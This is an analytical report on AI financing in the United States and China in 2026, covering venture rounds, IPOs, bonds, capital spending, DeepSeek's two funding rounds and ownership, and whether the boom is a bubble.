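If AI companies had taken 88.8% of Chinese venture investment too, they would have raised about $21 billion, still less than a tenth of the American amount.

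AI is the main reason the American total is so large. Companies outside AI, such as drug companies and makers of industrial software, raised about $30 billion in the United States and $14.8 billion in China. That gap of about two to one is much smaller than the gap in total venture funding.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI listings

Venture figures leave out IPOs such as Anthropic's. The company priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, with trading on Nasdaq due to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). It sold 956 million new shares for $79.4 billion before fees. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million shares for about $2 billion, which isn't equity financing. If the underwriters use their whole option to buy 147 million more shares, Anthropic will raise a further $12.2 billion.

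Anthropic reportedly priced its IPO at $83 per share, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic alone raised far more than the $54 billion that LSEG counted for Hong Kong and Shanghai by late August.

OpenAI has postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027 and is meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

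With Anthropic's listing included, AI's share of American IPO money in 2026 depends heavily on whether SpaceX counts as an AI company, much as the Chinese share depends on CXMT. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, raised $75 billion in June, a few months after it bought the AI developer xAI. In a commentary that Stanford and colleagues include, J.P. Morgan's Ginger Chambless expected all other American IPOs in 2026, excluding the giants, to raise $60 billion to $70 billion. Adding the midpoint of that range to the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings gives a total of about $219 billion for the year. Anthropic accounts for 36% of that total, and counting SpaceX as an AI company raises AI's share to 70%.

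The comparable figures for Hong Kong and Shanghai were 19% without CXMT and 35% with it. All four figures are minimums because they leave out smaller AI listings, and the Chinese data end in August.

Venture data excludes money that companies raise after going public. AI's share of American venture investment may therefore fall in 2027 even if Anthropic keeps raising as much as before.

### How large the gap is

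Depending on what is counted, the United States is ahead by anything from about two to one to more than twenty to one.

| Measure | Period | United States | China | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rounds of at least 100 million yuan | First half of 2026 | 2.46 trillion yuan | 126 billion yuan | 19 |
| All venture investment | First quarter of 2026 | $267 billion | $20 billion | 13 |
| AI venture funding | 2023 to 2026 | Over $380 billion | Barely a tenth of that | About 10 |
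| Technology IPOs and bonds | Two years to August 2026 | Over $1.3 trillion | $217 billion | Over 6 |
| AI capital spending | 2026, forecast | About $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
| Data-centre capacity | End of 2025 | 52 gigawatts | 28 gigawatts | 1.9 |

The figures for large AI rounds are Zhidongxi's, from *超3000亿！中国AI创企半年猛吸金* (Yang, 2026). The list has 71 American rounds and 77 Chinese ones, so nearly the whole gap comes from the size of the rounds. But the American total looks too high, because it includes $232 billion for OpenAI from two investments, while PitchBook records a single round of $122 billion. The extra $110 billion is probably an earlier announcement of part of the same round. Removing it reduces the gap from 19 to about 14.

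American headlines can also overstate new money by counting earlier commitments. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that investors had already committed, according to Stanford and colleagues.

Yap compares first-quarter venture investment across all industries. The American figure, $267 billion, comes from PitchBook. Using PitchBook's total for China, $23.9 billion, narrows the gap to a factor of 11. Zero2IPO counted 234.4 billion yuan (about $34.5 billion) for the same quarter, which would narrow it to less than 8. But that comparison makes China's total look too large relative to the American one, because Zero2IPO includes private-equity deals and PitchBook's American total doesn't.

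Boston Consulting Group's estimate of one to ten for AI venture funding, which Yap quotes, covers private rounds only. The estimate nominally runs to 2026 but probably leaves out most of that year, because its American total of just over $380 billion is slightly less than PitchBook's for 2023 to 2025 alone. The first half of 2026 added another $356 billion in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index, which The Bamboo Works quotes, shows a wider gap for 2025 alone, with $12.4 billion of private AI investment in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, or one to 23.

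The gap of just over six to one for IPOs and bonds comes from the Bloomberg article that Thairath Online retells. That figure covers all of technology and excludes private rounds, where the American lead is largest. In bonds alone, American technology companies had issued $578 billion by August 2026, about 15 times as much as Chinese ones. Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceX issued a third of the American total.

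Capital spending is what companies pay for lasting assets such as chips and data centres, wherever the money comes from. Rhodium Group expects it to double in China this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), with ByteDance's plans contributing most to the increase, and puts the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American level. Other forecasts of the gap are similar. The Bamboo Works reports that the investment company Capital Group expects large American technology companies to outspend their Chinese counterparts by 6.7 to one in 2026, down from 7.5 to one in 2025. A Moody's forecast in Caixin Global (2026) implies a ratio of between five and six to one.

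Adding capital spending to venture funding would count some of the same dollars twice. AI labs spend much of the equity they raise on computing power from cloud companies, which use that income to build more data centres.

The International Energy Agency's data-centre figures, reported by Caixin Global, measure electrical capacity rather than money. They show the smallest gap, partly because land and construction are cheaper in China. However, data centres also store photos and run online shops, and a gigawatt supports less AI if the chips are worse. The agency expects the United States to reach 100 gigawatts and China 67 by 2030, so China would grow faster in percentage terms but fall further behind in gigawatts.

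### Cash, loans and bonds

The AI share leaves out profits and debt, so it depends on how companies pay for their data centres. Meta could pay for one with a bond without changing America's AI share, whereas if Alibaba sold shares to pay for an identical one, the sale would add to Chinese equity financing.

Rhodium's survey of 13 Chinese companies covers Huawei and three state telecom operators as well as cloud companies, model developers and data-centre operators. It doesn't include ByteDance, so the forecast of 932 billion yuan evidently covers more than the surveyed companies.

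Capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu totaled 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Their combined free cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate minus capital spending, went from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in those six months. The combined free cash flow of the five big American spenders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) also fell, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

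Capital spending does not include all of the cost. In the second quarter, Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which reduced its operating cash flow and were not counted in its capital spending of 59 billion yuan.

The American and Chinese companies covered their funding shortfalls differently. The five American companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, mainly by issuing long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Their first-half total was more than three times the $44.7 billion that IT Juzi counted in private rounds for all Chinese AI companies over the same six months. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and share sales. Rhodium slightly overstates the difference when it says they haven't yet turned to bonds. Zhipu issued 20.14 billion yuan of convertible bonds in September, and Chinese technology companies as a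 whole sold more bonds by August 2026 than in the same part of any year since 2016.

Comparing equity alone can therefore either understate or overstate the American lead. It leaves out bonds, which add to that lead, but also the profits and loans of the large Chinese internet and telecom companies, which are much closer to their American counterparts than Chinese start-ups are to OpenAI.

Chinese companies' reluctance to issue bonds is surprising, because they can borrow cheaply. Large Chinese technology firms paid average interest of about 1.9% on their bonds in 2026, according to Thairath Online, more than three percentage points below the American average. Some of that gap only reflects lower interest rates and inflation in China, and a loss-making lab couldn't borrow on the same terms as a profitable giant. Selling shares is relatively expensive for Chinese cloud companies. Moody's notes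 that their shares trade at lower multiples of earnings than those of American rivals, so they must give up more of the company to raise the same amount.

Moody's attributes the difference partly to the United States having a deeper market for the bonds of financially strong companies. It also says Chinese cloud providers have been cautious about debt because they could pay for much of their new spending from internal cash flow and savings. Moody's thinks they may issue more bonds as that cash runs down.

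American companies also rent data centres on a large scale. The six largest cloud companies have about $1.2 trillion of data-centre leases, according to Caixin Global, including more than $820 billion for leases that haven't started yet. A lease lets a company use a data centre without raising the money to build it, but someone else still has to raise that money.

### Is China's pool of capital too shallow?

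Yap argues that a lack of money, rather than technology, is the biggest threat to the next generation of Chinese AI companies. Their costs are rising. CXMT has been raising memory prices for months and refused to give even Huawei a discount, and engineers who specialise in language models are among the best-paid technical staff in China. Chinese software companies sell mainly at home, so they will take longer to become profitable. State banks have orders to lend to technology companies, but their bad loans elsewhere are growing. Yap is a financier and has an interest in this conclusion, but Rhodium also finds that a lack of finance, as well as a shortage of chips, limits Chinese AI spending.

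The main reply is that Chinese companies need less money. UBS estimates that they train models for less than 10% of what global leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend, according to Thairath Online. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) describes how export controls and scarce finance pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient, sometimes by accepting less accuracy to make them faster and cheaper. Many also release their models openly to attract users, and hope to make money later from cloud and support services. Yap cites an estimate that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones by October, down from seven months at the start of the year.

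If Chinese labs really needed only a tenth as much money as their American rivals, they would be equally well funded at a gap of ten to one. In PitchBook's figures for early 2026, the gap was 26 to one, so they would have had about 40% of what they needed. Comparing IT Juzi's $44.7 billion for China in the first half with PitchBook's $355.9 billion for the United States gives a gap of eight to one, which would have left them with slightly more than enough. The second comparison mixes two providers, but it includes DeepSeek's round in June and many of the yuan rounds that PitchBook seems to miss.

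UBS's 10% figure covers only training. Labs also pay for the computing power to run models for customers, and that cost grows with each new user. Chinese labs have worse chips and pay more for each unit of AI processing. UBS estimates that the average price of access to major Chinese models is under 20% of what comparable foreign rivals charge, so a Chinese lab has to sell more than five times as much usage to earn the same revenue. Low prices attract customers, but they also make the lab more dependent on investors.

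Low spending also doesn't prove low need, because a lab that can't buy enough chips will spend less on training even if it would benefit from spending more. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium, and more capital wouldn't have solved that. Chinese developers have clearly learned to build capable models with limited resources, but they might still want ten times the computing power and build better models with it.

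Chinese households have about $26 trillion in savings, so "shallow" is also an odd description of the country. Those savings readily reach AI companies when the public can buy shares in them. CXMT raised $9.8 billion in its IPO, and the shares it sold were worth about $55 billion at the close of the first day of trading. CXMT could not have sold them all at that price, which was high because buyers were competing for scarce shares. Still, Chinese companies and their underwriters traditionally set IPO prices low to protect buyers, so the amounts raised understate how much investors would pay.

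Funding for AI companies is less steady in China than in the United States. Technology shares fell sharply in the days before CXMT's debut, and regulators, state funds and large investors acted to support the market. In September Zhipu sold slightly more shares than in July but raised half as much money. An American cloud company whose share price falls can still issue bonds, but a Chinese lab with no profits has few alternatives to selling shares. Rhodium therefore expects the growth of Chinese AI to depend on the stock market.

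The state could make up some of the difference. The Bamboo Works reports that officials were considering a plan to invest around 2 trillion yuan over five years in a national network of AI data centres. That is about 400 billion yuan a year, or more than 40% of the capital spending that Rhodium forecasts for 2026. But Rhodium expects state investment to stay focused on chips rather than model developers, so the labs would benefit mainly through cheaper and more plentiful computing power. They would still have to raise their own equity, in a market where the record is DeepSeek's $7.4 billion, compared with OpenAI's reduced target of $20 billion.

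## How concentrated the money is

The AI share measures how much of the total financing went to AI companies, not how evenly those companies divided it. A share of 50% could mean that a thousand AI companies each raised a little, or that one company raised all of the AI money. In 2026, however, a few rounds were large enough to noticeably change the share itself.

In IT Juzi's data for the first half, DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot raised 93 billion yuan of the 307.7 billion that went to AI companies. Taking the three out of both the AI total and the 633 billion for all companies gives:

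(307.7 − 93) ÷ (633 − 93) = 0.40, or about 40%

AI companies took 48.6% of Chinese equity financing in 2026. Without the three biggest fundraisers, their share would have been almost nine points lower, but still a large part of the market.

### Companies, deals and cities

The 93 billion yuan is about 30% of IT Juzi's AI total. In 杨's list of large rounds for Zhidongxi, the same three companies raised about 90 billion yuan, which is 71% of the list's total because the list covers far fewer companies. The 71% fairly describes large rounds for model and software companies, but 30% is the better figure for the whole sector, including robots and chips.

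The 77 rounds Zhidongxi counted went to 58 companies. Five of them took 78% of the money: the three model developers, the AI drug company Helixon, and SiliconFlow, which sells access to AI models. The other 53 shared about 27.5 billion yuan, an average of roughly 520 million each.

Three model developers received most of the money, although developers of general-purpose models had only 12 of the 77 rounds and companies that build AI applications had 33. 杨 concludes that money is tilting towards applications, but that is true only of the number of rounds.

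The same pattern appears across all start-ups. From April to June, megadeals brought in $19.3 billion of the $26.7 billion that DealStreetAsia counted in Greater China, or 72%. Their share in October was also 72%. In May, 6.6% of deals took 76.6% of start-up funding. The megadeal share can be misleading because the $100 million threshold is fixed. If every round doubled in size, more rounds would cross the threshold and the megadeal share would rise, even though each start-up's share of the money stayed the same.

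Hangzhou ranks first among cities because of one company, DeepSeek. The city's six rounds on Zhidongxi's list raised 50.7 billion yuan, but DeepSeek raised 50 billion of that, and the other five rounds raised about 700 million in total. Beijing's 42 rounds raised 46.3 billion. StepFun raised about four-fifths of Shanghai's 26.8 billion. Together, the three cities took 98% of the money on the list. In a wider count, four cities received 86% of AI funding.

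Beijing's position is more secure. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) puts the city's first-half total at more than 30% of the national total, which implies a national total of about 300 billion yuan. The city is therefore probably using IT Juzi's figure or something close to it. Moonshot raised 18.1 billion yuan, less than a fifth of Beijing's 95 billion, so the city would still be a major centre without it.

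### DeepSeek's first round

DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng also started, had paid for the lab from its own balance sheet, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). In April the round under discussion was at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By June DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation that Dina puts between $52 billion and $59 billion.

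The Information reported on 26 June that Anthropic's Mythos had spooked DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. This is more direct evidence of a Mythos effect than the timing of the round. According to Gordon, DeepSeek also raised money because it needed something to offer its researchers, whom rivals were courting with stock options and high valuations.

The terms gave Liang nearly all the power. 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, retells The Information's account of them. Investors paid into a limited partnership that Liang manages, which then invested the money in DeepSeek. In a limited partnership, the managing partner makes the decisions and the others supply capital, so these investors had no votes. In return for giving up votes and accepting the five-year ban on selling, they received priority access to financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds.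 Liang's team also demanded the real identities of the investors behind every participating fund.

The national AI fund, the only outside investor with votes, put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, about 2% of the money.

All this comes from unnamed sources. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) warned in July that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms, that reports gave different amounts and stakes, and that investors might pay in less than they had promised.

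### DeepSeek's second round

DeepSeek began another funding round in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*. It raised the target twice. By August it was reportedly seeking close to $8 billion at a valuation of about $74 billion, according to DealStreetAsia's *When will the music stop for China's AI listing boom?*. On 8 October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) put the round at 80 billion yuan or more. Reports that week ranged from $12 billion to $15 billion, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

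DeepSeek registered the new capital on 17 November. The final amount was reportedly 105.5 billion yuan, or almost $16 billion. Adding the 51 billion yuan that 钛媒体 reports for June brings the total DeepSeek raised in 2026 to about 156.5 billion yuan.

Thirty-one investors joined through a partnership that now owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. Multiplying each investor's share of the partnership by 105.5 billion gives a rough idea of who paid what:

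| Investor | June round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | – |
| Tencent | 10 | 10.1 |
| CATL | 5 | 10.1 |
| China Mobile | – | 8.1 |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8.1 |
| Monolith (venture firm) | not reported | 7.6 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| JD.com | 3 | – |
| National AI fund | 1 | not reported |

The registry doesn't give the price. The 31 investors' registered contributions to the partnership total only 3.4 billion yuan, a formal figure that could easily be entered in a carelessly compiled database as the size of the round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the valuation after the round at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Excluding the new money, the valuation is about 50% higher than in June.

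DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026; not the 杨 who compiled Zhidongxi's list) reports that the company turned down an investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure, and some others decided to wait after adding taxes and fees to the price. Firms that had invested in June had priority.

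DeepSeek's second round is large enough to distort the figures for a whole quarter. From July to September, IT Juzi counted 424.8 billion yuan in total, including 166.7 billion for AI and robots. If companies other than DeepSeek raised the same amounts from October to December, the AI share would be 39% without DeepSeek's round and 51% with it.

DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare its listing on the STAR Market, and a CITIC Securities affiliate is among the largest investors in the second round. Gordon reported in July that the listing could come as early as the second quarter of 2027. If the five-year lock-up still applies after the listing, the June investors will be unable to sell their shares until 2031, even though public investors can trade theirs.

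### Who owns the shares

The last measure of concentration looks at owners. *Built and Owned*, a report from August 2026 by the corporate-data firm WireScreen, traces the shareholders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu through Chinese company filings. Its method is to follow each shareholder back to its own owners and multiply the stakes along the way. Tencent, for example, has 9.57% of the partnership from DeepSeek's second round, and the partnership has 17.27% of DeepSeek:

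0.0957 × 0.1727 = 0.0165, or about 1.7%

Together with what Tencent bought in June, that makes roughly 4% of the company, for about 20 billion yuan and no votes.

The same few investors have backed most of the five companies. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three, although both develop competing models. The venture firm HongShan holds shares in four. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%. Founders still control most of the companies. Liang held 81.6% of DeepSeek in August, and Yang Zhilin held 51.8% of Moonshot's Beijing company. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has less than a quarter of the shares but controls the company through shares with extra votes.

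State ownership is harder to see. None of the 13 direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen found 18 government bodies that together hold 18.1% through funds and partnerships among those shareholders. The national pension fund holds the most, 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%. Thirteen of the 18 hold 0.6% or less each. WireScreen records stakes held by state-owned companies (4.5%) and guidance funds (3.6%) separately and advises against adding them up.

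The state held 0.28% of DeepSeek in August, about what the national AI fund's 1 billion yuan would have bought in June. That figure predates the second round, in which state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom acquired about 1.8% between them, without voting rights.

These percentages cover only the Chinese operating companies. Offshore holding companies file nothing in China, so Moonshot's state shareholders may own less than 18.1% of the whole group. The owners named in the filings may also hold shares for someone else. WireScreen attributes 1.7% and 1.0% of DeepSeek to two of Tencent's founders and treats these stakes as personal holdings. But together they almost exactly match the stake that Tencent's 10 billion yuan would have bought in June, so the founders may just be the registered owners of a Tencent investment vehicle.

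Fortune (2026) described the large Chinese rounds in May as financing of national champions by government entities and state-backed companies. That fits StepFun, which had several Shanghai state investors in its January round, but not DeepSeek's first round, where the founder alone put in 20 times as much as the state fund. The state has more influence through controlling who may invest than through its own investments. Fortune also reports that in late April China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its clearance.

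### The American giants

AI money is even more concentrated in the United States. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, or 67.3% of global AI venture funding, according to PitchBook data quoted by The Bamboo Works. The largest part was OpenAI's $122 billion round, which Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* dates to March.

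The three make up a slightly smaller share of the worldwide total than of their home country's total, so the table compares each country's top three with that country's own total.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Top three's share in the United States | Top three's share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: all AI companies | First quarter (US), first half (China) | 73% | 30% |
| Large AI rounds only | First half | 95% | 71% |

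The broad American figure is based on PitchBook's data, and the Chinese one is based on IT Juzi's. Both figures for large rounds come from Zhidongxi, whose American total probably counts part of OpenAI's money twice. Correcting for that lowers the 95% figure only to about 93%.

xAI, the third American company, barely affects the result, since its $20 billion was less than an eighth of the $172 billion. In China, DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in the first half, more than StepFun and Moonshot combined, and its second round made the gap much wider. By the end of 2026, China's private AI funding may be more concentrated in one company than America's.

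### Do AI companies take money from other sectors?

If AI companies took every additional yuan from someone else, other companies would have lost as much as AI companies gained. Zero2IPO's figures for January to September allow a rough test. AI and robot companies raised about 128 billion yuan in those months of 2025 and 400 billion in 2026, an increase of 272 billion. All other companies went from about 606 billion to 536 billion, a fall of 70 billion:

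70 ÷ 272 = 0.26, or about 26%

If companies outside AI would otherwise have raised the same amount as the year before, the funding they lost equaled about a quarter of what AI companies gained. The true figure could be higher, because a recovering market might have increased funding for everyone, or lower, because some older industries were losing investors anyway.

DeepSeek's list of investors also suggests that much of its money was never available to other start-ups. Liang, Tencent, CATL, JD.com and NetEase put up 41 billion of the 50 billion yuan in June. Liang would probably have funded the lab anyway, as High-Flyer had before, and there would have been no funding round for databases to include. In the second round, industrial companies and their investment arms supplied nearly half the money. Others invested through funds. Monolith's fund for the deal raised money from 13 listed companies,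 including the bubble-tea chain Mixue and the miner Zijin. If Mixue hadn't invested in DeepSeek, it might have spent the cash on shops, paid it out as dividends or kept it in the bank, but it is unlikely to have invested it in a biotech start-up. Tencent is different because it regularly invests in many kinds of start-ups.

Some of this money may also be counted twice. MetaX, an AI chip designer that raised billions of yuan in its IPO, is another investor in Monolith's fund. If it invested some of those proceeds in the fund, that money counts as equity financing for both MetaX and DeepSeek.

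A shortage of bankers may be limiting listings on Hong Kong's stock exchange. The city's regulator now presumes that a senior banker who manages six or more active listings is overstretched, according to DealStreetAsia. Banks therefore choose the biggest deals, which are currently in AI. Gordon Crosbie-Walsh of the advisory firm ARC Group expects some smaller candidates to wait until the second half of 2027. More than 340 companies were in the queue in August, and 87 had listed in the first half. DealStreetAsia says that clearing the queue at this pace would take well over three years, but at 87 listings per half-year it would take about two. The AI boom is therefore an obstacle for a small medical-device maker in the queue, even if investors have plenty of money left.

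A broader version of the argument is about public money. Mint reports that the hundreds of billions of dollars China spends each year on domestic technology leave less for rural education and the social safety net. It quotes the economist Loren Brandt, who sees "massive misallocation" throughout the economy. Electric cars are the cautionary example. The consultancy AlixPartners expects only 15 of 129 brands to be financially viable by 2030. This is a serious criticism of industrial policy, but the AI share of equity financing can't be used to test it, because that share doesn't include subsidies or school budgets.

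### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay more for shares than the companies' future profits justify. Nobody knows those profits yet, so people arguing over whether there is a bubble rely on indirect signs.

Several Chinese investors accept that there is a bubble and don't mind it. Hu reports that Yuan Bing, chairman of TCL Capital, told a conference that a bubble in a young industry is a sign of life and can be healthy. Benjamin Zhou of Jinqiu Capital agreed, because the money helps the industry develop and rewards early investors. Both own stakes that gain value as prices rise. But Zhou also remarked that some of his companies were pursuing two or three rounds at once although little about their businesses had changed. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital described start-ups quoting different prices depending on whether investors signed within three days, a week or a month.

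The healthy-bubble idea has some merit. If investors overpay for a lab's shares, the lab still has the money, and the chips and research it buys remain when the valuation falls. But the companies and the country benefit at the expense of the investors who bought last.

Low revenue is the strongest evidence for the sceptics. Rhodium estimates that revenue from the surveyed companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of their spending on AI infrastructure this year, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). All Chinese AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year. DeepSeek earns only part of that, yet its valuation is more than eight times the total. Zhipu was worth over HK$1 trillion in June, more than a thousand times its 2025 revenue. The 8% figure is a little unfair, since data centres last for years and one year's revenue would hardly be expected to pay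 for them. Growth could also make today's multiples look reasonable, but it would have to be very fast.

Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Chinese technology companies are struggling to find the money to keep up. It appeared on 20 November, three days after DeepSeek registered a funding round that had more willing investors than it could accept. When money is this concentrated, the industry as a whole may be short of capital while one company has more offers than it wants, so investor demand for that company is weak evidence of demand for the others.

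Sean Xiang, who runs the investment firm Hermitage Capital, told DealStreetAsia in August that the market was "in the second half of a bull market". He expected AI listings to remain possible for another six months. The market showed other signs of excess that month. Unitree's shares rose 629% on their first day, after an IPO in which only 0.018% of online applications won an allotment. An unnamed venture capitalist said that owners of ageing technology companies were relabelling them as AI in order to sell them. Relabelling also raises the AI share of financing if the database classifies these companies as AI.

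Share prices, including those of CXMT and Zhipu, then fell far below their summer peaks. Biren's shares dropped 12% in October after it sought about $510 million from a share sale.

Whether investors lost money depends on when they bought. Zhipu's September price was still six times its January IPO price, and CXMT's shares were probably still worth more than twice their offer price even after halving. People who bought in July lost about half. CXMT's market value fell by around 2 trillion yuan, about 30 times what it raised in its IPO.

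Private investors had not pulled back by early December. Manus, which makes AI agents, raised more than $500 million in the same October week that Biren's shares dropped, according to Peng. DeepSeek raised its second round at a higher valuation than its first, although the investors had probably agreed the price before the worst of the fall in share prices. Private prices usually react late, because a start-up that doesn't need money can put off its next round instead of accepting a lower valuation.

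The delay can't last if the exchanges stay weak, because most investors in AI companies expect to get their money back through listings. In *The AI bust is a growing threat to China's economy* (Ma, 2026), an analyst warns that Xi Jinping needs a strong stock market to sustain AI funding. DeepSeek's planned listing will be the largest test of whether the market can provide that support, and its early investors can't sell their stakes before then.
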